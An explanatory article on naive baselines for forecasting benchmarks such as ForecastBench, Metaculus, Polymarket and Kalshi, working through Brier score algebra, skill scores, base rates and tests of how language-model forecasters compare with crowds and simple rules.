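# Status-quo, base-rate and random-walk baselines on geopolitical and economic forecasting benchmarks

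## Forecasting questions, their scores and what a naive baseline is

A forecasting benchmark is a set of questions about future events, many of them about elections, wars, inflation and share prices. People or AI systems answer each question with a probability, and the organisers score the answers once they know what happened. A naive baseline is a forecast produced by a fixed, simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "this happens about one time in ten", without judgment about the particular question. Researchers compare a forecaster's score with the baseline's score on the same questions, because the forecaster's score is hard to interpret on its own.

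### How a question works

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks whether a politician will claim by 31 December 2024 to have lost a major election in a G20 country because of a "deepfake", an AI-made imitation of a real image, video or recording. The question's criteria define a major election as one with more than 3 million votes cast. The question resolves Yes if this happens and No otherwise. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) included the question in a survey. Participants saw the background, the criteria and the Metaculus crowd's latest probability, which was 29% on 12 July 2024. They gave their own forecast as a number between 0 and 100 and explained it.

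An economic question from the same paper is "Will inflation (core CPI) be above 3% next month?" Core CPI is the consumer price index without food and energy. A statistical release resolves this question, and the platform's rules determine which release counts. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, GJ Open uses the first published figure without rounding and ignores later revisions, so 1.011 counts as above 1.01. ForecastBench uses the latest available data. Statisticians revise some series, such as GDP, so the two rules can give opposite answers to the same question.

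Wording about time can also change how a question resolves. On GJ Open, a question about an event "before" a date generally closes as soon as the event happens, while a question about a situation "as of" a date stays open until that date. If a government falls and returns to office within the window, a question on whether it will fall before the date could therefore resolve Yes, while one on whether it will be out of office as of the date could resolve No.

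### Where the questions come from

Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and publishes an aggregate, the community prediction. In February 2026 it launched FutureEval (Metaculus, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI systems with that community and with selected Pro Forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round, ten Pro Forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin that chance could easily explain.

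Good Judgment is a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research project on crowd forecasting. It runs the public site GJ Open and sells forecasts by superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The project became known through a four-year tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes hundreds of questions in that tournament, on topics including regime change, elections and the eurozone crisis.

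Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if an event happens. For a one-dollar contract, a price of 29 cents implies a probability of roughly 29%.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, takes its market questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, the play-money market Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It generates its dataset questions from templates, using public databases such as the conflict database ACLED, the US economic database FRED and Yahoo! Finance. The overall score gives the two types equal weight, regardless of how many forecasts each has. The first comparison with humans included 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market forecasts, so each market forecast counted about five and a half times as much as each dataset forecast.

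### The Brier score and the constant forecast

The usual score for such forecasts comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which proposed it for forecasts of rain. On a yes/no question, the score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of Yes and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. The score for a set of questions is the average. Lower is better. Always giving the correct answer 100% scores 0, always giving the wrong answer 100% scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The crowd's 29% on the deepfake question would score 0.08 if the answer were No and 0.50 if it were Yes.

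Brier's original formula, which GJ Open still uses, adds up the squared errors for both answers, so its scores on yes/no questions are exactly twice these values and can be halved for comparison. A 50% forecast, for example, scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports f, their expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f = p.

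Nearly the same algebra gives the score of a rule that never looks at the question. Suppose a rule gives the probability c to every question in a set, and a share b of the questions resolves Yes. Each Yes costs (1 − c)² and each No costs c², so

score = b(1 − c)² + (1 − b)c²
= b − 2bc + c²
= b(1 − b) + (c − b)²

The first term of the last line depends only on the questions. The second is the penalty for choosing a constant other than b. With b = 0.3, that is, with three questions in ten resolving Yes:

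| Forecast on every question | b(1 − b) | (c − b)² | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (certain No) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Although certain No is right seven times in ten, it scores worst of the four because each miss carries a full-point penalty. Its score equals b, the share of questions that resolve Yes, so it beats a constant 50% forecast only when b is below a quarter.

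Brier worked a similar case with ten days, three of them rainy. Always forecasting 30% scored 0.42 on the doubled scale and always forecasting 20% scored 0.44, which is 0.21 and 0.22 after halving. Nobody knows b in advance, so Brier's forecaster would have to estimate it from the climate record, as a political forecaster would estimate it from past cases. But an estimate that is off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the halved score, so a rough historical frequency does almost as well as the best constant chosen in hindsight.

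Platform questions resolve No more often than Yes, and on a lopsided set a forecaster can score well by always forecasting No. If 5% of the questions resolve Yes, a 0% forecast on every question scores 0.05 and a 5% forecast on every question scores 0.0475. In Karger and colleagues' first round, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096. A 0% forecast on every question would earn the same score on any set in which 9.6% of the questions resolved Yes. A low score on a lopsided set may therefore reflect no knowledge of any single question, since giving every question the same forecast doesn't identify the few events that will happen. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as its example of high quality with little value.

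### Four simple rules

A constant percentage is the crudest naive baseline. The rules that matter for political and economic questions are a little better informed:

- Predict no change: the present state of affairs will still hold on the resolution date. This is the status-quo forecast.
- Quote the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened.
- Extrapolate a time series, carrying its latest value or its trend forward.
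- Repeat the crowd price, the current probability on a prediction market or forecasting platform.

Copying a crowd price takes no judgment, but the price contains the judgment of everyone who traded or forecast, so it is a much harder baseline to beat than the others.

The status-quo forecast is easy to confuse with an always-No forecast, which answers "No" to every question. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, one question asked whether Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) would retake Khartoum by 31 March 2026, and the crowd put the probability at 3%. The status-quo answer was No. If the question had asked whether the city would stay out of RSF control, the status-quo answer would have been Yes, while an always-No forecast would have predicted that the RSF would retake it.

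### Skill scores and the Brier Index

A skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline on the same questions. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's, which is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes. Zero means the forecaster matched the baseline, and a negative value means the baseline did better.

A skill score depends on the baseline, so it is hard to interpret unless the baseline is named. Brier's ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. Their skill is 0.55 against a constant 30% (which scores 0.42), 0.62 against a constant 50% (0.50) and 0.68 against a certain No (0.60).

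In March 2026, ForecastBench began presenting scores as a Brier Index, calculated as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) proposes the index and argues that squared probabilities mean nothing to most readers. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' Brier score at the time, 0.086 after an adjustment for question difficulty, becomes 70.6. A forecaster who said 70.6% before every event that happened and 29.4% before every event that didn't would get the same result. The index is not a percentage of correct answers, since someone who says 51% before every event that happens and 49% before every event that doesn't leans the right way each time but scores only 51.

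A forecaster can score above 50 on the index without knowing anything about individual questions. Forecasting 30% on every question scores 54.2 if 30% of the questions resolve Yes, and forecasting 5% on every question scores 78.2 if 5% do.

Kučinskas and colleagues also state that the index rewards honest forecasts as the Brier score does, because a higher index always goes with a lower Brier score. A reader disputes this in a comment under their post, and is right for a single question. In that case, the index falls linearly with the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster does best by rounding to 0% or 100%. Over hundreds of questions the problem largely disappears, because the average Brier score settles near its expected value, which honest forecasts minimise. Both measures rank forecasters in the same order on a given set of questions.

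### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Two forecasters can reach the same Brier score by different routes, and a standard decomposition, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, separates them. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let group k hold a share w of all forecasts, let f be the probability stated in it, and let d be the share of its questions that resolved Yes. Then

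Brier score = b(1 − b) + sum of w(f − d)² − sum of w(d − b)²

The first term is outcome uncertainty, the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall share of Yes outcomes as the probability. The middle term is miscalibration, which is zero if events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster gives. The last term is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, and it lowers the score.

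A forecaster answers 100 questions, of which 30 resolve Yes. The forecaster gives a probability of 10% on 60 questions, and 6 of those resolve Yes. On the other 40 the forecaster gives 60%, and 24 resolve Yes. Miscalibration is zero. Discrimination is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, so the score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15. A constant forecast of 30% is just as well calibrated, but it puts every question in one group, where d equals b. Discrimination is therefore zero, and the formula reduces to the identity for constant forecasts.

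Zhu and Ebert explain that an analyst can always fix calibration after the fact by replacing each stated probability with how often the events given that probability happened, but this correction adds no discrimination (which they call "resolution"). For example, if 30% of the events happened, the correction turns a forecaster who always says 50% into one who always says 30%.

Discrimination is an imperfect measure of knowledge on mixed political questions because it depends partly on wording. Merkle and Hartman point out that "Yes" has no common meaning across questions about stock indices, disease counts and wars, and that relabelling the answers changes both calibration and discrimination. Suppose that the status quo survives in 90 cases out of 100. If every question asks about change, a forecaster who gives change a 10% chance each time scores 0.09 with zero discrimination. If half of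 the questions are reworded so that Yes means no change, with the 10 upsets split evenly between the halves, the same beliefs become forecasts of 10% on one half and 90% on the other. The score is still 0.09, but uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and discrimination from zero to 0.16. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the decomposition over many possible regroupings of the answers.

### Scores from different question sets

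Because b(1 − b) depends on the question set, raw Brier scores from two different sets cannot be ranked against each other. In ForecastBench's first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same prompt and supporting information, scored 0.107 on market questions and 0.138 on dataset questions in the 200-question set that humans also answered. On the full set of 1,000, half of which paired two events and asked about their combinations, it scored 0.078 and 0.169. The model looks better on market questions and worse on dataset questions in the full set only because the questions differ. Timing can also distort a comparison. GJ Open averages a forecaster's score over every day on which a forecast was active, so late updates count, whereas ForecastBench takes one forecast on a due date.

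ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the adjustment penalizes errors less on hard questions and rewards success less on easy ones. For market questions, the market's own Brier score measures difficulty. For dataset questions, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and estimates both together. Forecasters who answered several question sets make it possible to compare others who had no set in common.

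The comparison between the original superforecasters and the latest models depends heavily on those links, because the two groups have no questions in common, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is therefore partly extrapolated. Good Judgment sells superforecasts and has an interest in the matter, but the institute concedes the point. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but notes that the extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. Comparisons with a naive baseline can avoid this problem, because an analyst with the necessary past data or prices can compute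 the baseline's score on exactly the questions that a forecaster answered.

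## Predicting that nothing will change

A status-quo forecaster has to know how things stand now and which answer would leave them unchanged, while a forecaster who always answers No needs to know neither.

Predicting no change and always answering No give the same forecast for "Will the prime minister resign by June?" but opposite forecasts for "Will this swimmer still hold the world record in June?", where answering No means predicting that someone will break the record.

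Polymarket's "Nothing Ever Happens" markets each bundle several unlikely events, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and bitcoin reaching $1 million, and let traders bet that none of them will occur. Always saying No in these markets therefore means betting that at least one will. According to Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*, the price of "Nothing" in the 2026 annual edition was 56%, and two other editions resolved No because at least one listed event occurred. Every event on the list could still be unlikely at that price, since ten independent events with a 5% chance each leave only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none occurs.

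Some questions have no status quo, such as who will win tomorrow's match. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) reports that 88% of 347,373 Kalshi markets had prices between 45% and 50% halfway through their lives. He attributes this to short-lived recurring contracts designed to be close to coin flips. A status-quo rule gives no answer for such contracts, though an always-No rule still does.

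Forecasting No with certainty on every question gives a score equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes, while forecasting the status quo with certainty gives a score equal to the share on which something changed. The two scores are the same if every question asks whether something will change. But platforms usually count how many questions resolved Yes and No, and analysts tend to treat No as a stand-in for no change.

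### Why most questions resolve No

Deadlines are one reason questions often resolve No. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) studied questions from GleanGen, a prediction market for Google employees. They point out that a question without an expiry date could never resolve No, since someone could always argue that the event hasn't happened yet. A deadline solves that problem, but it also means that an event that happens late counts as a No. Precise wording also makes No more likely, because an event has to meet every condition in the criteria. If a question requires a signed ceasefire by Friday, a ceasefire signed on Saturday resolves it No, and so does an unsigned one on Thursday.

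Question writers also pick events that would make news. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks, with geopolitical risk the largest category. Its examples include a Pakistani strike on India by Friday and a US bank failure by 31 January. Of the 2,821 markets, 199 concern conflicts and resolve daily or weekly. If a platform asks every week for a year whether one country will strike another, and a strike comes only in the last week, the series produces 51 Nos and one Yes.

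The third source of Nos is splitting one event into several questions. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues explain in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that the conditions in a Polymarket market must cover every outcome, and only one may resolve true. A race with eight candidates therefore yields one Yes and seven Nos. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the extreme case of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question about each. Adding those questions to a set of 100 in which 40 had resolved Yes would lower the Yes share from 40% to 20.5%.

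On the conclave questions, answering No with certainty scores 0.01, and giving every candidate 1% scores 0.0099. Paleka and colleagues also imagine a better-informed observer who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others, which scores 0.0085. Knowing the field well improves on the flat 1% by only 0.0014, because 95 of the questions were easy for everyone.

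Other ways of creating question sets raise the share of Yes answers. When researchers write questions from news reports after the fact, the set leans towards things that happened, because newspapers seldom report that an expected event did not occur. Selecting questions by resolution date can have the same effect. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024. The question could not resolve No before 2036, so it could only be in the dataset if it had resolved Yes.

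### How often the answer is Yes

Polymarket's accuracy page showed 73.3% No and 26.7% Yes across all resolved markets in April 2026. By the identity for constant forecasts, forecasting a 0% chance of Yes on all of them gives a Brier score of 0.267, which is worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Always forecasting 26.7% gives 0.267 × 0.733 = 0.196, which is better than either.

The share of Polymarket questions that resolve Yes depends on which questions an analyst counts. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, drew a stratified sample of 3,000. For the half that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, a constant forecast at that half's Yes rate scored 0.216, which implies that about 32% resolved Yes. For the half that resolved before 2025, the figures are 0.233 and about 37%.

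Over the long run, about 30% of the human-written questions on Metaculus have resolved Yes, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system of AI agents wrote 1,499 questions, mostly on politics, policy and economics, to resolve in late 2025, and 29.1% of them resolved Yes.

The share of questions that resolve Yes is higher on Kalshi. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports that 42.3% of 1,531 Kalshi questions from September 2021 to November 2025 resolved Yes, with wide differences between categories. Nel kept no more than two questions from any recurring series, which removes many near-identical contracts. Edelstein (2026), in *Better To Bet On ‘No’ In Order To Win Money At Kalshi*, reports a lower share, about 32%, for markets on whether a specific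 person or company will do a specific thing.

Hypermind is a play-money prediction market, and 70% of its markets are about elections and geopolitics. Over its full history, 38% of its yes/no markets resolved Yes.

| Question set | Period | Yes share | Score of certain No | Score of best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, all resolved markets | to April 2026 | 26.7% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Polymarket, Li and colleagues' sample | from 30 June 2025 | about 32% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
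| Metaculus | long-run | about 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Metaculus | March to July 2020 | about 54% | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Bosse and colleagues' AI-written questions | October to December 2025 | 29.1% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Kalshi, Nel's set | September 2021 to November 2025 | 42.3% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Hypermind, yes/no markets | May 2014 to July 2026 | 38% | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Always forecasting No with certainty scores worse than a constant 50% forecast on every row. Servan-Schreiber reports this result for Hypermind and infers that its questions were contested rather than safe. The inference is weak, because a certain No scores worse than 50% on any set in which more than a quarter of the questions resolve Yes. Polymarket's full list also meets that condition, even with its long shots included.

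The 2020 row comes from a rough count that Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, made that July. Since 1 March, 54% of the site's yes/no questions had resolved Yes, as had 62% of those in its pandemic section. Timing may explain part of the jump. When a site opens many questions at once, Yes answers can arrive within days, while most No answers have to wait for the deadline, so a count taken after four months would overstate the share of Yeses. But the pandemic also made unusual things happen, and it made "no change" ambiguous. When infections double every week, "no change" could mean that the present number holds or that the present growth rate holds, and the two assumptions lead to different forecasts for almost any threshold.

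### Change at a constant rate

A certain status-quo forecast ignores how long the status quo has to last. The simplest refinement assumes that change arrives at a constant rate r, so that in any short stretch of time the chance of change is r times the length of the stretch, however long the present state has already lasted. Divide the time to the deadline, T, into n equal parts. The status quo survives each part with probability 1 − rT/n, and it survives all of them with probability (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−rT), so

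chance of change by time T = 1 − exp(−rT)

Suppose that leaders of some kind leave office at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one departure for every five years in power. The table shows the chance that such a leader will leave before the deadline, and the expected Brier scores of two forecasts. The first gives "no change" a probability of 100%, and the second uses the probability from the formula.

| Deadline | Chance of departure | Certain "no change" | Forecast from the formula |
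|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 − exp(−0.05) = 4.9% | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| 2 years | 1 − exp(−0.4) = 33.0% | 0.330 | 0.221 |

The refinement makes little difference at three months but removes a third of the error at two years. With this departure rate, a forecast of "no change" made with certainty scores worse than a constant 50% once the deadline is more than about 17 months away, because the chance of departure then exceeds 25%.

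A forecaster can also use the formula to update when nothing happens. If the leader is still in office after the first of the two years, the chance of departure before the original deadline falls from 33% to 18%. Late updates count on GJ Open, so a forecaster who makes only these updates can still gain on rivals who leave old forecasts unchanged.

When Yes means no change, the forecast is exp(−rT) instead. If the world record in the swimmer's event is broken 0.2 times a year on average, the chance that the present record survives for two years is 67%. An always-No forecaster does not need this calculation, because its answer is the same at every horizon.

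A constant rate describes some political change poorly. Elections concentrate departures on known dates, so a leader who faces voters in month 20 is much more likely to still be in office at month 19 than the formula implies, and less likely at month 21. Forecasters usually estimate the rate by dividing the number of past changes by the years observed, so it depends on which past cases they count.

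### A bot that only buys No

On 12 April 2026 the artist and software engineer Sterling Crispin published the code of a Polymarket trading bot called Nothing Ever Happens, which shares its name with the bundled markets and buys only No. "Why predict the future when 73.4% of all Polymarkets resolve as No?" he wrote. The announcement went viral. Crispin told his followers not to expect profits, and Protos describes the bot as losing money. The dashboard he posted showed a $2,859 portfolio that was mostly for demonstration, so the bot's record is weak evidence of whether the strategy is profitable.

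A No contract costs q dollars and pays one dollar if the answer is No, so the expected profit in dollars is the probability of No minus q. If 73.3% of markets resolved No, a trader who bought No on every market at 73.3 cents would break even before fees. At 75 cents, the trader would lose an average of 1.7 cents per contract.

Crispin acknowledged that the bot has to buy below 73 cents in the long run. He set its ceiling at 65 cents and had it look for new markets priced closer to 50. But a price of 50 cents is evidence about how likely No is to win. The bot's profit depends on how often No wins in markets it can buy at that price, whereas the 73.3% is an average over all markets, including those where No costs 95 cents or more.

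In a hypothetical set of 100 markets, prices match the true probabilities, with No costing 95 cents in 60 markets and 40 cents in the other 40. On average, 57 of the first group and 16 of the second resolve No, for a total of 73. The bot's price ceiling excludes the first group, so it buys one No contract in each of the other 40 markets, spending $16 and collecting $16 on average. It makes no profit even though most markets resolve No, because the prices already reflect that base rate.

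The bot can make money only if traders systematically overprice Yes, and there is some evidence that they do on Kalshi. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) examined 41.6 million trades and found that traders buy Yes too eagerly in markets that mostly settle No. In markets on a single person or company, about 61% of purchases are of Yes. Long shots on Kalshi are also overpriced. People who buy contracts for less than 10 cents lose over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earn a small positive return. That favours buying No when it is the favourite, but most such contracts are priced above Crispin's ceiling.

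His preference for new markets is better supported. Srinivasan (2026), in *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds*, reports that prices in 2.24 million resolved markets behaved more like probabilities as the event approached, so any mispricing should be larger early on. But that mispricing need not favour buyers of No. In a small set of 25 Polymarket markets priced between 45% and 55%, the event happened 60% of the time, so a buyer of No would have lost money. Across 9,222 Polymarket markets, Servan-Schreiber finds that the price halfway through a market's life differed from how often the event happened by an average of only two percentage points.

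### Whether accuracy is just saying No

Sceptics can also use the same base rate to question forecasters' skill. If most geopolitical questions resolve No, a forecaster who habitually doubts that events will happen could look well informed about Sudan, Taiwan and the eurozone without knowing much about any of them.

Pratt and colleagues tested this explanation on PaLM 2, a Google language model with training data up to July 2022. They asked it about 78 GleanGen events that were open on 1 August 2022 and compared its answers with the market's prices that day. With a plain prompt, the model scored 0.122 and the market 0.133 (lower is better). They then scored the events that happened and those that didn't separately, and averaged the two results with equal weight. On this measure the market did better, scoring 0.175 to the model's 0.196, because the model had beaten it only on events that didn't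 happen.

They also reworded every event as its opposite, such as changing "Candidate A becomes president" to "Candidate A does not become president". This separates the two rules, because a status-quo forecaster predicts the same outcome under either wording, while an always-No forecaster contradicts itself. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. PaLM 2's averaged 0.25 for the original events and 0.60 for their opposites, a sum of about 0.86, so some of its low probabilities came from a tendency to answer No regardless of what No meant.

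This lean can explain the model's narrow lead over the market, but not its whole score. The scores don't support Pratt and colleagues' conclusion that the model's accuracy came from the lean and not from forecasting ability. The separate results imply that about a quarter of the 78 events happened. If so, a certain No every time would have scored about 0.25, and no constant forecast could have scored better than about 0.19. The model scored 0.122, so it must have told some likely events from unlikely ones. Equal weighting is also biased, because it treats the set as if half the events had happened. Under this method, a forecaster who correctly gave every event a 25% chance would score 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

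PaLM 2 is an old model, and later work doesn't show that all models lean the same way. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, but no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no". In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), the median forecast of twelve models was 60% on 31 Metaculus questions, only 14 of which resolved Yes, so those models would have done better by predicting No more often.

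A change in the share of questions that resolve Yes is a harsher test of the sceptic's argument, because habitual doubt scores well only while that share is low. A flat forecast of 30% on every Metaculus question scores 0.21 when 30% resolve Yes. When 54% resolve Yes, as they did from March to July 2020, it scores 0.31, much worse than a constant 50%, and the score for predicting No with certainty goes from 0.30 to 0.54. A forecaster whose good record came only from doubt would have lost it within months.

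Yes/no markets on Hypermind, a platform devoted mostly to elections and geopolitics, had a higher Yes share than Metaculus's long-run average. Their prices still scored 0.111 once halved to the usual scale, against 0.236 for the best constant forecast, which gives a skill score of 0.53. This somewhat overstates the market's skill because it averages scores over every day of trading, including the last days, when the answer is often nearly known. Even so, the best constant forecast closes less than half of the gap between always saying No with certainty and a perfect score, while the market closes more than two thirds of it.

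A change in the share of questions that resolve Yes can also make a model appear to improve. In Li and colleagues' Polymarket sample, Claude Opus scored 0.207 on questions from before 2025 and 0.193 on those from mid-2025 onwards. Outcome uncertainty, the b(1 − b) term, fell by 0.018 between the two periods because fewer questions resolved Yes, which is more than enough to account for the 0.014 improvement in the score. Calibration also improved, but discrimination, the model's ability to pick out the events that would happen, fell from 0.048 to 0.034, perhaps because some of the earlier outcomes were in its training data.

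Assuming that unlikely events won't happen seems to have worked worst on military questions. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined long-shot trades, those at a price of 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of them succeeded, but in markets on military and defence matters 52% did. The figure counts trades rather than questions, and successful long shots surged shortly before these markets resolved, when some buyers may have had inside information, so it doesn't mean that half of all improbable military events occur. But a trader who bet against every one of these military long shots would have lost about half of those bets.

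## Historical frequencies as forecasts: tests on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi

A forecaster who is certain that nothing will change loses a full point whenever something does. Forecasting the base rate avoids such losses. How well this works depends on which past cases count as comparable, and base-rate forecasts come in three grades.

- A pooled rate is a single number for every question on a platform. If 35% of past questions resolved Yes, the forecast is 35% each time.
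- A category rate is the same for every question under one heading, such as elections or AI, but differs between headings.
- A question-specific rate comes from past cases chosen for one question. For a question on whether a prime minister will survive a confidence vote, it could be the share of earlier confidence votes that prime ministers survived.

A pooled rate, like any constant forecast, has zero discrimination. Category rates distinguish between categories, but the gain is usually small. If half of the questions belong to a category in which 20% resolve Yes and half to one in which 40% do, the best pooled rate (30%) has a Brier score of 0.21, and using each category's own rate lowers it to 0.20.

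A question-specific rate can do much better, but it counts as a naive baseline only if a fixed procedure selects the cases. Otherwise someone has to choose them, and choosing well takes judgment about the particular question.

### One election, two base rates

In January 2020, a forecaster could have defended either of two base rates for the question "Will Donald Trump win the presidential election in November?" Between 1948 and 2016, sitting presidents won 8 of the 11 elections in which they stood (73%), and the party in the White House won 9 of all 18 elections (50%). The 11 cases resemble Trump's more closely because he was a sitting president, but the 18 cases are a larger sample of the same kind of contest.

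The reference-class problem is that any event belongs to many sets of past cases, and these sets give different rates. The rates don't show which set to use.

Choosing only the most similar cases doesn't solve the problem, because each added condition leaves fewer of them. In 8 of the 11 elections, the president's party had held the White House for only one term, as Trump's had, and the president won 7 of those 8 (88%). Even with all 11 elections, the standard error of the win rate is about 13 percentage points.

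Trump lost, so the forecasts of 50%, 73% and 88% score 0.25, 0.53 and 0.77. But one election can't show which reference class was best, because an event with a 73% chance fails to happen 27% of the time.

Laplace's rule of succession reduces the problem for small classes by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Seven wins out of eight then become 8/10, or 80%, and eight out of eleven become 9/13, or 69%. The rule also prevents a forecast of 0% for something that has never happened in the few cases on record, but it doesn't help with choosing the class.

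Category rates use the platform's own labels, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a reference class. This makes the rule mechanical and easy to test, but a label like "politics" groups events as different as a cabinet resignation and a budget vote.

### Rates known in advance and rates from the test itself

A forecaster can only use the base rate of questions that have already resolved. Researchers often compute the baseline from the test questions' own outcomes instead, which gives the constant forecast that would have scored best. Li and colleagues did this for Polymarket, and Nel did it for Kalshi.

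Calculating a pooled rate with hindsight makes little difference to its score, as in Brier's rain example. In Li and colleagues' data, 37% of the earlier questions resolved Yes. Forecasting 37% for every later question would have scored about 0.219, compared with 0.216 for the best constant forecast chosen with hindsight. In Nel's test, 40% of the 300 questions resolved Yes, compared with about 43% of the other 1,231 questions in the dataset. Forecasting 43% instead of 40% would have added less than 0.001 to the score.

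Hindsight helps category rates more than it helps a single pooled rate. Nel's 300 questions fall into 13 categories, and among those with at least 20 questions, the Yes share ranges from 21% for elections to 60% for companies. Forecasting each category's share would score 0.224, compared with 0.241 for the pooled rate. But even if all 13 categories had the same underlying rate, fitting 13 numbers afterwards instead of one would improve the score by about 12 × 0.24 / 300, or 0.010, by chance. That leaves roughly 0.007 of the 0.017 improvement for real differences between categories. A forecaster who estimated the 13 rates from an earlier batch of 300 questions would probably lose that much to estimation error.

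### Category rates against the Metaculus community

In April 2023, the analyst Vasco Grilo tested category rates as forecasts for yes/no questions on Metaculus. For each question, his reference class was the questions that shared at least one category with it, and he used only information available when the question was published. He compared the scores with those of the community prediction, which is the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones.

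| Questions | Category rate | Community, whole lifetime | Community, 10% into lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.247 (1,372 questions) | 0.127 (1,735) | 0.160 (1,667) |
| AI only | 0.248 (56) | 0.210 (64) | 0.226 (64) |

Over the lifetime of all questions, the community's error was about 49% lower than the category rate's. The figure is approximate because Grilo left out questions that Metaculus had published in groups, while the community's scores include them.

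The category rate's Brier score of 0.247 was surprisingly poor, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. If these questions had resolved Yes at Metaculus's long-run rate of about 30%, forecasting 30% on every question would have scored 0.21. Either this set had a more even split of Yes and No outcomes, or the category rates were poor estimates, perhaps because some categories had few earlier questions. If the rates were poor, part of the community's lead comes from a weak baseline. Measured against a score of 0.21, the community's skill would be 0.40 over the questions' whole lifetime and 0.24 early on.

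On AI questions, the community's skill against the category rate was only 0.15, and 0.09 early on. A second Metaculus aggregate, which gave more weight to users with good track records, scored 0.160 on the same 64 questions, so the community's low skill doesn't show that the outcomes were unpredictable.

Metaculus staff reviewed 64 AI questions and reported that the community "robustly" beat naive baselines, with a score of 0.207. Their baseline for yes/no questions was a flat 50%. Grilo's category rate scored almost the same as 50% on AI questions, so using it instead would hardly change the result. But with only 64 questions, luck could affect the score considerably. In the staff's own simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The staff also consider it an open question which reference class is best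 for judging a track record, since accuracy on chip exports or company funding may be a poor guide to accuracy on when a new kind of AI will arrive.

### Why a lifetime average flatters the crowd

Grilo's category rate was fixed when the question was published, so a lifetime average gives the crowd an advantage from reading later news, as it did on Hypermind.

Suppose that 30% of questions resolve Yes, and that the crowd at first knows nothing else about them. It forecasts 30% on each and scores 0.21, the same as the base rate. Halfway through each question's life, events settle the answer, and the crowd moves to 0% or 100%. Its score averaged over the question's life is then 0.105, a skill score of 0.50, even though it predicted none of these events. The Metaculus community showed about the same skill over the whole lifetime of all questions.

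The early score is therefore the fairer comparison. The community's 0.160 gives a skill score of 0.35 against the category rate, so the community already had most of its advantage near the start. Some news had arrived by then, since a tenth of a year-long question's lifetime is about five weeks.

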